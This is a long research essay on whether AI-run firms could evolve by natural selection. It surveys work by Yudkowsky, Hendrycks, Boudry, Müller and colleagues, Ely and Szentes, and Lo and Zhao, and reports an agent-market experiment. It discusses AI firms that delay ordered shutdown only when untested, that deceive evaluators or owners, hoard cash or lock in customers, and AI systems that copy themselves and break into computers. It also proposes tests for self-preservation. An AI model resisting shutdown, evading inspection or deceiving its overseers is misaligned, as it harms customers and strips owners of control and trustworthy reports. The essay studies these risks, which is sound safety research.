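Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition and limited resources are not enough to make corporations evolve. Much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, whom it can't copy when it founds another company. If a corporation's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, the effects of selection last only about four generations. In the example above, a descendant four copies away would keep only a sixteenth of its ancestor's difference from the mean.

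DNA makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage has 768 generations to spread, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. Corporations, Yudkowsky estimated, had gone through at most ten generations. The essay ends with a list of properties that together let evolution build complex adaptations:

- entities that replicate
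- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the two
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births that replace a large part of the breeding population
- many rounds in which all of this stays true

The pseudonymous writer Gwern reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that corporations vary and undergo selection but don't replicate. Large differences in efficiency persist between companies for years. If the best companies could clone themselves, their descendants should have driven the others out of business. But a company's spin-off may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful.

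Gwern also points out that a bankruptcy provides very little information. A company makes millions or billions of decisions, and its survival or failure is a single yes-or-no result for all of them together. Markets can still favor good decisions by comparing many companies, but this is slow and very expensive. Accurate copying would not solve this problem, because it would preserve a firm's bad decisions along with its good ones.

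A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that selection can matter even if it builds nothing complex. For example, if a self-replicating nanobot lost the circuit that stops it from multiplying and its offspring inherited the fault, a single round of selection could be disastrous.

An AI-run firm could lose a limit in the same way. Suppose 1,000 firms have a rule against launching copies without their owners' approval, and one of them loses the rule in a software update. If the number of other firms stays at 999 while the faulty firm and its descendants double in number every month, there will be 1,024 of them after ten months, slightly more than half of all the firms. This assumes that the copies can pay their bills and that nobody intervenes.

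This reply largely succeeds for the traits that matter here. Hoarding cash and renewing contracts automatically are simple policies that already exist, so selection would only have to spread them. Yudkowsky's argument still counts against the idea that selection alone would produce an elaborate strategy for resisting closure. He notes that in corporations, intelligent people supply the complex designs, and bankruptcy adds only a little information about which ones work. AI systems could supply such designs too, and selection could then spread them.

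### What human firms pass on

Some economists see more heredity in ordinary firms than Yudkowsky or Gwern does. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, play a role like that of genes. A bank's routine for checking loans, for example, can outlast the employees who created it. A firm opening another site can use its own routine as a template, whereas a rival that sees only the results has to guess at much of it. *From Firms to Computation* notes that routines, unlike genes, operate inside rules that people designed.

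Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen extend this idea in what they call generalized Darwinism. They hold that variation, selection and inheritance can explain change in social populations as well as biological ones, although the mechanisms differ. On their account, firms pass on routines, and market competition selects among the firms that use them. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection that chief executives can't be copied, but routines must still keep their useful features when copied.

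Spin-offs provide some evidence that organizations pass on traits that affect survival. Steven Klepper found that car companies founded by former employees of leading American car makers tended to last longer than other new entrants. The founders may have brought good routines with them, but leading companies may also have attracted able people who were more likely to run good companies anyway. In a 2002 study of Silicon Valley law firms, Damon Phillips found that when lawyers left to found a new firm, what they took with them improved the new firm's chances of survival but reduced those of the old one. Copying an AI-run firm's software, by contrast, would take nothing away from the original firm.

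Routines can also spread between existing firms. But another reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who had followed efforts to bring statistical quality control to American manufacturers, observed that few companies had adopted it after several decades. Heredity in human firms therefore seems weak, though probably strong enough to affect a few generations of spin-offs.

### The conditions for firms that can be copied

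The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes up Gwern's argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) and concludes that AI would remove the obstacle. Owners could copy a skilled AI worker, then a whole team that works well together, and eventually the template for an entire company. The essay is about AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and Patel is only 25 percent confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. Its argument is best tested against each condition separately.

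Owners can easily create variation by giving each copy different prices, customers or instructions. The changes don't have to be random, since Godfrey-Smith counts selection among deliberate designs as natural selection too. But owners can also remove variation. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt the instructions of nanodevices so that changing one bit would scramble all the instructions. An owner could similarly reject any copy whose configuration file differed from the original. The copies could still differ in what they remembered or learned from customers, and new copies would inherit these differences if the owner copied the memory too.

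Many firms also depend on the same few AI models. If a supplier's update makes every firm more cautious about spending, average retention will rise without any selection, and the change will appear in the second term of the Price equation.

**Differences in survival and copying** among AI-run firms could be large, but they must depend on the firms' own traits for natural selection to occur. Mona's loss-making café, for instance, survives only while someone funds it. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar effect inside the body, where a cell's fate depends mostly on what happens to the whole organism. Likewise, the survival of a hundred AI-run firms with one owner may depend on the owner's fortunes. Selection is still possible where owners choose which firms to copy.

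Godfrey-Smith (2009) defines reproduction as the production of a new individual, caused mainly by an existing one of the same kind. The parent doesn't have to contribute material. Retroviruses evolve although the infected cell supplies all the matter for new virus particles, and a firm could similarly have offspring without giving them money or staff. But if an existing firm installs a rival's software, the rival hasn't produced a new firm, so the investigator should record the change as adaptation.

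Growth can be hard to tell from reproduction. A forest of quaking aspens, for example, may be a single genetic individual with one root system. Patel expects easy copying to make firms much larger, since a firm that can copy its own workers has less reason to buy services from others. The economy might then contain a few huge firms with many internal copies, and selection between firms would have little to act on. Patel doubts that one firm would take over everything, because even an excellent planner needs profits and losses to correct its mistakes.

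**Heredity.** A firm's files can be copied exactly, but the new firm still lacks its parent's customers and reputation. The Institute for Autonomous Companies, which promotes this kind of competition, concedes in *Darwinian Competition Among Autonomous Firms* that trust in a brand takes time to build and can't be copied. Differences can also grow after launch, as when Skyfall's network of agents rewrote its own rules. Patel says firms will guard their data and models more closely once labor is easy to copy. Traits may therefore pass mostly between firms with the same owner.

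Investigators should measure heredity separately for each trait, and some months after launch, because almost every copy matches its parent on the first day. If parents differ by 60 points in retention and their copies differ by 30, the copies have kept half the difference. Some of this resemblance may come from having the same owner or the same customers. To allow for that, investigators can measure how closely unrelated firms with the same owner, market and AI model resemble the parent, and count only the copy's extra resemblance as evidence of heredity.

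Natural selection needs enough rounds to spread a useful trait. Software can be copied in minutes, but customers may need months to show whether a firm is any good. Suppose one firm in a thousand has a useful trait and all its successors inherit it. If firms with the trait leave 50 percent more successors per round than others, the trait will reach half the population in about 17 rounds. If they leave 3 percent more, it will take about 234. At four rounds a year, the larger advantage would take about four years and the smaller one about 58, and the trait would have to stay useful throughout. Selection could therefore spread a large, simple advantage while the market stayed much the same, but a long series of small improvements would probably take too long.

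AI-run businesses do not yet form an evolving population. None is known to have produced independent copies because it did well, and Claudius's newer shops count as branches of the same business. Researchers therefore can't yet estimate heredity among AI-run firms, no matter how accurately the firms' files can be copied.

### Survival without copying

A population can change a great deal without any copying. Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this culling and gives the example of a disease that kills more individuals of one type than of another before any of them reproduce. He does not count culling by itself as evolution by natural selection, though he accepts that the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Yudkowsky compares culling to stars, because those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but the survivors do not pass on their longer lives to new stars.

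Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-run firms have contracts that customers find hard to leave. These firms each have a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, and the others each have a 30 percent chance. If no new firms enter, about four of the ten are expected to remain after 20 years, along with fewer than one of the other 990. Firms with these contracts would then make up about 82 percent of the expected survivors, up from 1 percent of the original firms. Differences in survival can thus make a rare self-preserving trait typical, but in this example only after nearly all the firms have failed. A steady supply of new firms without the trait would keep its share much lower.

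Culling also cannot produce a combination of settings that no firm already has. Suppose a strategy for avoiding closure depends on 20 settings, and each firm has an even chance of starting with each one right. Only about one firm in a million would have all 20 right, so a population of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. With copying, firms with 14 right settings could leave more descendants, some of which might acquire a fifteenth. This would work only if each additional right setting helped by itself.

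Survivors can also take over a market by growing. In the retention example, suppose all firms start with the same number of customers, no firms open or close, and each year low retainers lose a fifth of their customers while high retainers gain a fifth. When the Price equation is applied to customers instead of firms, average retention again rises from 50 to 56 percent in the first year. After ten years at these rates, high retainers would have 98 percent of the customers.

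No firm reproduces in this example, but structural inertia serves the same function as heredity because each firm keeps the policy that made it grow. An investigator who finds no copying among AI-run firms should therefore still check whether firms with self-preserving traits are gaining customers and keeping those traits as they grow.

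## Identifying who or what does the selecting

Selection among AI-run firms often works through people's decisions, such as when an owner copies or closes a firm, a customer leaves, or a lender refuses more credit. Selection could therefore resemble dog breeding, in which people keep the animals they like. It could also resemble the spread of antibiotic resistance, in which the bacteria that are hardest to kill multiply although nobody wants them to. Researchers have argued since 2023 about which comparison fits AI.

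### Breeding and blind selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that selection usually produces selfish creatures because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who return favors. He expected competition to push companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective systems, which he thought would be deceptive and power-seeking.

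In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds became meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They agree that feral AI would be dangerous, but warn that domesticated AI could be too, since people have bred fighting dogs and may select AI systems for use as weapons.

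On this view, market competition can work like selective breeding if customers and regulators want the right things. Airlines compete hard, but flying became safer because they lost passengers after accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But this example supports the argument only where failures are visible. The customers of an AI-run bookkeeping firm may never learn that it kept money it should have refunded.

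In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the journal PNAS. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes, according to the abstract in The Living Library. They consider breeding riskier than Boudry and Friederich do. Farmers bred animals for traits that left them controllable, but selecting AI systems for intelligence also makes them better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

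Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that imperfect control favors whatever evades it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-run firms delay when their owners order them to shut down, and ten of these delay only when nobody is testing them. A test that catches the other 90 removes most of the delaying firms, but the ten that remain can all pass it. If owners then copy the firms that passed, they will copy some of those ten too.

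Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that greater intelligence does not bring a desire to escape, noting that chess computers now far outplay people and are no harder to control. The April paper had objected that many users and companies select AI systems, with no central breeder. Boudry replied that medieval dogs and crops had no central breeder either, and that breeders with different tastes pull a population in different directions. If some users select AI systems for offensive hacking, Boudry argued, the harm comes from what those users want. PNAS published a letter condensing these arguments in July.

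In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) countered that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and broken into other computers to do so. These systems had not evolved this ability, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Apparent deception by a language model also differs from deception by an evolved creature, because the model's future copies do not depend on whether the deception works.

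That last argument is much weaker for AI-run firms. A firm that misleads customers about how to cancel keeps collecting their fees, and its owner may copy it because those fees make it profitable. Successful deception then does affect how many times the firm is copied.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that selection can favor deception even while people control reproduction. In the paper's model, AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. If fooling the human evaluators earns a system more computing power than its real ability alone would, selection favors both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. For firms, bank statements would be harder to fake than a favorable report to the owner, but an accurate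 profit figure can still include fees from customers who were unable to cancel.

Another objection is that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues. This may be true, but traits such as the renewal clause described earlier can spread without one.

### Owners, customers, lenders and platforms

Several parties select among AI-run firms at once, and each sees only part of any one firm. These parties include platforms such as app stores, payment companies and suppliers of AI models.

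| Who selects | What they decide | What they usually see | What could spread unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Which firms to close, fund or copy | Profit, cash and the AI system's own reports | Contracts that are hard to leave, flattering reports |
| Customers | Whether to stay | Price and everyday service | Obstacles that appear only when they try to cancel |
| Lenders | Whether to extend credit | Cash and past repayments | Hoarding of cash that customers are owed |
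| Platforms | Whether to allow access | Complaints and detected violations | Violations that are hard to detect |

Each of these decisions can be deliberate even if no one intended the overall result. Suppose an owner has 100 bookkeeping firms, half of them with contracts that renew automatically. The owner closes the 20 least profitable firms, five of which have such contracts, and copies the 20 most profitable, 15 of which have them. If the copies use the same contracts, the number of firms with automatic renewal rises from 50 to 60. The owner chose which firms to close and copy but may never have read the contracts.

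Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* moves from methodical selection, in which breeders deliberately pursue a trait, to unconscious selection, in which they change a breed just by favoring certain animals. The renewal clause spreads by unconscious selection. Comparing markets with breeding is therefore reassuring only about traits that the people selecting can see and care about.

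Boudry's point about breeders with different tastes applies better to customers than to owners and lenders. Some customers want cheap bookkeeping and others want careful bookkeeping, so they favor different firms. Nearly all owners and lenders prefer firms that don't run out of money, so they would push the population of firms toward any trait that brings in cash, including one that harms customers.

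To find out who is selecting, an investigator should record who made each decision to close, fund, leave or copy a firm, and what that person knew. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) recommends something close to this for AI systems in general. It proposes that developers keep lineage records of instructions, memories, tools and settings. It also recommends checking whether a system can create new instances, pass on its features, vary them, undergo selection, and act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services and the like. For firms, the records should also name whoever approved each copy.

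The investigator can then test whether a trait spreads by intention. Before owners decide which firms to copy, the investigator could give a randomly chosen half of them a summary of each firm's cancellation terms. If these owners copy fewer firms with renewing contracts than the others do, the contracts were spreading partly because owners hadn't noticed them. If both groups copy such firms equally often, the owners either want the clause or don't mind it. Telling them about it would then achieve little, so the remedy would be to change what they gain from it.

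### Self-promoting machines and what buyers can see

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices can stop AI systems from favoring their own reproduction. In their model, each firm runs one machine, which turns electricity into output. The machine's software devotes the first *h* units of output to building new machines, each with a copy of its software, and the rest to goods for people. Production uses up the old machine, so the economy keeps going if each machine builds exactly one replacement (*h* = 1). People control the electricity but cannot rewrite the software.

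Suppose a software error produces a few machines that build 1.2 replacements each. If buyers can read the software, the price of these machines can fall to zero. A firm that owns one loses money by letting it build worthless copies, so the firm cuts the machine's electricity and the faulty machines fail to spread. They would still multiply if buyers could read the software but paid the same price for every machine.

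If buyers can't read the software at all, every machine costs the same and gets the same amount of electricity, so the faulty machines outgrow the others. The only outcome that further errors can't upset is one in which machines build only machines and people get no goods.

Ely and Szentes's main result is that the same is true when buyers can see almost everything. In this version, buyers observe how many machines each machine built, with a small error. They can identify a faulty machine only if its reading is too high to have come from a normal one. Even if people destroyed all the new machines whenever that happened, the faulty type would multiply in each generation by

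*h* × (probability that the reading looks normal)

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, with large errors rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). A machine that builds 1.01 replacements gives a suspicious reading only 0.5 percent of the time, so its type grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005. A machine that builds 1.05 replacements gives a suspicious reading 12.5 percent of the time. Destroying the copies with suspicious readings would reduce its type's growth factor to 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and stop it from spreading. Monitoring therefore stops large distortions, but a small enough one always spreads because, as distortions get smaller, the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage.

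The result depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1.01 replacements would give a suspicious reading 5 percent of the time. The formula would then give 0.96, and the proof would fail. Growth by a factor of 1.005 is also slow: a type would take about 1,400 generations to multiply a thousandfold.

Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. The owner of 1,000 copies of an AI-run firm could average their accounts, and might find that they spend 1 percent too much on opening new branches even if no single firm's accounts looked odd. The extreme outcome, in which people control the electricity but get nothing from it, is even less plausible, because real owners would probably intervene much earlier. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is open to invasion, but not that it would reach this outcome.

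Price can act as a selector among AI-run firms only if buyers know what they are buying and pay less for firms that promote themselves. An investigator could check whether firms that spend more on copying themselves sell for less than other firms with the same profits.

### People who choose which AI systems to restore

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a different kind of human choice. AI systems with the same policy form a lineage, and each copy can either serve people or use all its resources to reproduce. Serving people (the aligned action) uses a fraction *c* of those resources. In each generation, a shock hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. An example is a fault in software that all the copies share. The copies then need to be restored, either by people or by the lineage itself.

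People try to restore the copies that served them. They restore a copy that did so with probability *s*, and one that did not with probability 1 − *s*. In the simplest case, where people offer help only after shocks, selection favors a lineage in which the share of aligned copies is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *k* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it, and *s* must be above one half. The share is zero if the result is below zero, and one if the result is above one.

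The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. A lineage that served nobody would grow fastest in good times, but the first shock would wipe it out if people chose perfectly and it could not restore itself. The second term is the reduction in that value when people make mistakes or the lineage can recover without their help.

Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of generations and serving people uses 5 percent of resources. If people always choose correctly and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favors a lineage that serves people 40 percent of the time. If people choose correctly only 90 percent of the time, the share falls to about 28 percent. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it falls to about 3 percent. When people choose correctly less than about 78 percent of the time, selection favors not serving them at all, even if the lineage depends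 on them completely.

A benefit that all lineages share gives none of them an advantage over the others. If one lineage makes people richer and they then restore every lineage more generously, the helpful lineage has used its own resources to produce a benefit that its rivals also receive. People face a similar problem with inspecting AI systems. Inspection takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave it to others.

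Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favor AI systems that provide too little service for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. However, if the AI systems depend on people for restoration, a decline in the human population weakens them too, so they cannot drive the human population to zero. Weak penalties don't deter self-directed behavior, and very strong ones can favor systems that only appear to comply or that evade control.

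No data support the model, and its insurance argument assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. If they all acted alike, selection would normally favor either always serving people or never serving them. Copies of an AI-run firm that share the same AI model and instructions may well act alike.

Ordinary trade also differs from the simplest case because customers pay for service when nothing has gone wrong. In the full model, selection favors serving people all the time if such rewards are targeted well enough to cover the cost of service. The difficulty is conduct that customers don't notice and so don't reward, such as refunding money they didn't know they were owed.

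For bookkeeping firms, a shock might be a faulty update that stops every copy for a month, after which owners and lenders decide which ones to restart. This gives a firm a reason to treat its owners and lenders well beforehand. But the reserve firms described earlier had the cash to pay for their own restart. If an AI system controls both the cash and the backups, a large reserve makes the firm safer but also removes one way people select among firms. Investigators should record who paid for each restart and whether anyone could have refused it.

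### An experiment with twenty arithmetic agents

The clearest evidence on selection without intent comes from an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round they all got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

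Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, each wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The other market had no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, so they had to use no more than 100 tokens per answer to break even. At first they used about 309.

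An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. The experimenters replaced it by choosing one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not plan to survive.

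Rewriting could change the prompts in a particular direction even without a market. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them. This kept variation and heredity but removed selection. Each condition had ten runs.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
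|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Fining errors produced accurate agents. Charging for tokens made agents brief but nearly useless, even though that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Accuracy and length are linked because the model solves these problems better when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Surviving prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founding agent.

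Comparison with the neutral condition changes how much of this to attribute to selection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points there without any market. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts more thorough. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market that fined errors, but ended only 27 points above the neutral level. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the neutral level, so selection there may have been stronger than the change from first to last round implies. The increase in token use where errors were fined did not differ significantly from the neutral result, so it may not be due to selection.

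The neutral condition replaced two agents a round, about the same as the token market, but the market that fined errors replaced only 0.74. Prompts in that market had fewer chances to drift, so the neutral result probably exaggerates the effect of rewriting there.

The experiment makes the dispute about breeding less decisive than it looks. People wrote the payment rules and controlled all the copying, so this was a breeder scenario, yet it produced a trait nobody was selecting for. Boudry could fairly reply that real customers would stop paying for wrong answers. That reply holds where customers would catch the error, as with a bookkeeper's totals that don't add up, but it is weaker for a tax return whose errors come to light years later.

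The study by Pilgrim and colleagues supports the view that competition can spread a harmful trait without intent, but leaves open whether self-preservation is such a trait. It did not measure self-preservation, and its agents could not hoard money, lock in customers, resist closure or make copies of themselves. It also used one model and one kind of task, and the agents did not trade with one another.

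### An experiment that would measure self-preservation

A follow-up could replace the arithmetic agents with simulated bookkeeping firms. Each firm would have customers and a bank balance, and could set its own contract terms and cash reserve. The starting instructions would not mention survival. Thirty firms would compete for 50 simulated months under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Which firms close | Which firms owners copy |
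|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Those that run out of money | The most profitable |
| Inspection | Those that run out of money or fail an inspection | The most profitable that pass |
| Neutral | The same number each month as under profit only, chosen at random | Firms chosen at random |

Matching the number of closures month by month would avoid the uneven turnover in the arithmetic experiment. The neutral firms would still trade, but their results would not affect whether they survived. The neutral condition is especially important here because language models have learned from stories about machines that resist being shut down. If rewriting added such ideas to the firms' instructions, self-preservation could increase without any selection.

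The experimenters would measure self-preservation outside the market, so that the results could not affect which firms survived. Every ten months they would give a duplicate of each firm the same situations. For example, the owner might order it to close and return its cash, a customer might ask how to cancel, or a backup server it was not authorized to use might become available. They would record whether the firm complied, delayed, hid money or tried to copy itself. They would also measure the accuracy of its bookkeeping, to see whether the firms that lasted also served customers well.

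Firms within a run share ancestors, so the run should be the unit of analysis, as it was for Pilgrim and colleagues. Ten runs were too few to settle whether the 29-point rise in their neutral condition was real, so a study of subtler traits would need many more. It should also use several models, both to operate the firms and to rewrite their instructions.

If firms resisted closure more often under profit only than under neutral conditions, selection would have increased self-preservation without anyone rewarding it directly. If inspection kept resistance at the neutral level, Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding would hold for owners who look beyond profit. If firms learned to pass inspections but still resisted in the separate tests, this would support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about imperfect control. If resistance stayed at the neutral level under profit only,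 even though firms could resist and had something to gain from it, that would be evidence against the worry, at least for markets like the simulated one.

Owners of real AI-run firms could run a simpler version by copying some firms at random alongside those they copy for their profits, then comparing each group of copies with its parent firms. A trait that increases equally in both groups comes from the copying process. If a trait is more common among the copies of profitable firms because it was already more common among their parents, the owners are selecting it, knowingly or not.

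## Working out whether survival rewards profit or self-preservation

A firm lasts only as long as it has money, and the policy that earns its owners the most can leave it too little cash to get through a run of bad months. Competition among AI-run firms may still favor profit, because owners tend to copy profitable firms and close unprofitable ones. Economists have used similar reasoning since the 1950s to defend their assumption that firms maximize profit.

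### The argument that only profit maximizers survive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that economists can predict which firms survive without assuming that anyone knows how to maximize profit. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. If only one road has gas stations, an economist can predict that the travelers still driving the next day will be on that road. Similarly, firms that make money stay in business, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

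On this account, firms need only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible. A mediocre AI-run bookkeeper can last for years if its rivals are worse or if it is lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A few long-lived AI-run firms would therefore be weak evidence of good policy unless an investigator knew how many similar firms had started.

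In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if firms' decisions came from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, 2017). He reasoned that a firm prospers and can expand if its decisions happen to match those of a profit maximizer, and otherwise loses resources and needs outside money to continue.

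Sidney Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that he examined this argument in his 1964 dissertation and found that its conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by Nelson and Winter in which Friedman's conclusion does hold. In this model, firms expand only by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed, and every firm has the same technology, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and take over.

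The most profitable policy may change when prices do. Heavy advertising might be profitable for an AI-run bookkeeper while few competitors advertise, then lose money once they all do. Winter also objected that large firms set most prices and quantities by routine instead of calculating the best choice each time. AI systems could make such calculations far more often, which would weaken this objection, but they would still face uncertain demand.

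Profit maximizers can also fail to survive where firms have market power. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm may outlast them by giving up some profit to hurt its rivals more than itself. An AI-run bookkeeper with half the market could do this by cutting its prices below cost, but the same cut by one of 200 small bookkeepers would have little effect on the others.

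### How a reserve prevents failure

Suppose an AI-run bookkeeping firm gains $1,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, so losing months are common. The firm keeps all its earnings and closes if its cash runs out. Write *x* for its starting reserve, *μ* for its average monthly gain and *σ*² for the variance of that gain (the standard deviation squared). If gains follow a bell curve, are independent from month to month and change the firm's cash continuously, then

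probability of ever running out of cash = exp(−2*μx*/*σ*²)

With money measured in thousands of dollars, *μ* is 1 and *σ*² is 16. A firm with a reserve of $8,000 has a 37 percent chance of failure, and a firm with $24,000 has a 5 percent chance, even if the two are equally good at bookkeeping and charge the same prices.

Steadier income also helps a firm survive. Suppose the firm with $24,000 could switch to riskier clients, raising its average gain to $1,500 a month and the standard deviation to $6,000. Its chance of failure would rise from 5 to 14 percent despite the higher average gain. Selection for survival can therefore favor cautious firms as well as firms that hoard cash.

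A firm that loses money on average will eventually fail with probability 1, and a reserve only delays the failure. The formula leaves out sudden large losses, such as a refund to every customer after a software fault, so it understates the risk of failure for many real firms.

### Why the best policy for owners ends in failure

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, add the payouts that owners normally want to the calculation. If the owner takes a fixed amount *w* each month, the average gain left in the firm is *μ* − *w*, which replaces *μ* in the formula. Taking $500 a month from the firm with $24,000 raises its chance of failure from 5 to 22 percent, and taking $1,000 or more makes failure certain.

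Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts counting for less, so earnings that stay in the firm forever are worth nothing to its owners. A firm maximizes profit by paying out nothing until its cash reaches a ceiling, then paying out everything above it. Each extra dollar of cash reduces the risk of failure by less than the one before, so at some point the owners do better to take the next dollar than to leave it in the firm.

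Whenever a firm with a ceiling on its cash reaches that ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will empty its account before the cash climbs back. That chance may be small, but it stays the same however long the firm has survived, so the firm eventually fails. A firm that keeps its earnings has a growing reserve and may never fail.

Dutta and Radner prove that the average time to failure is finite. For a firm that starts with its cash at the ceiling *b*, it works out as

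average life = (*σ*²/2*μ*²)(exp(2*μb*/*σ*²) − 1) − *b*/*μ*

The table applies both formulas to the bookkeeping firm.

| Reserve or ceiling | Chance of ever failing if the firm keeps all earnings | Average life if it pays out everything above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 37% | 6 months |
| $16,000 | 14% | 3 years |
| $24,000 | 5% | 11 years |
| $40,000 | 0.7% | 95 years |

Selection can therefore spread a high cash ceiling even if nobody values it. Suppose owners launch 500 firms from each of two software templates, choosing between them for their invoicing features. One template happens to pay out all cash above $8,000, and the other all cash above $24,000. Each firm starts with its cash at the ceiling. If nobody rescues a firm or opens a new one, about 5 of the low-ceiling firms and 435 of the high-ceiling firms will still be open after two years.

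The theorem is less alarming for firms with patient owners. If an owner discounts future payouts by 1 percent a month, the most profitable ceiling for the bookkeeping firm is about $37,000, and the firm lasts 66 years on average. At 5 percent a month, the most profitable ceiling is only about $14,000, and the firm lasts 26 months on average. An owner might be that impatient because the same cash could launch other profitable firms, so in practice maximizing profit shortens a firm's life mainly when its owner has better uses for the money.

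### Whether investors would fund firms that hoard

Firms that keep their earnings might never get started if investors insist on the highest possible return. Dutta and Radner find that investors can insist on this only if the market return equals the most that the best firms could pay. They argue that the market return is normally lower because firms differ in productivity. A firm that could pay 15 percent when investors require only 10 can put another goal ahead of profit and still pay investors what they require.

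In one of their examples, an entrepreneur pays investors the normal return but takes no pay, and leaves the remaining money in the firm, which gives it a chance of surviving forever. Few human founders could do this for long, but an AI manager needs no salary. Suppose investors in the bookkeeping firm require $500 a month. If a human founder takes the other $500, the firm is certain to fail. If an AI manager leaves it in the account, a firm with $24,000 has a 78 percent chance of never failing. The owner would have to accept a normal return and leave the surplus in the firm.

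Owners' patience also affects which firms grow. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models an economy in which owners can invest only in their own firms. If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns the higher return drives out the other. But a more patient owner can outgrow a more profitable rival. Suppose two firms start with equal capital. One owner earns 10 percent a year and reinvests 95 percent of capital and earnings, while the other earns 7 percent and reinvests 99 percent. The first firm's capital grows by 4.5 percent a year and the second's by 5.9 percent, so after 50 years the second firm is about twice as large.

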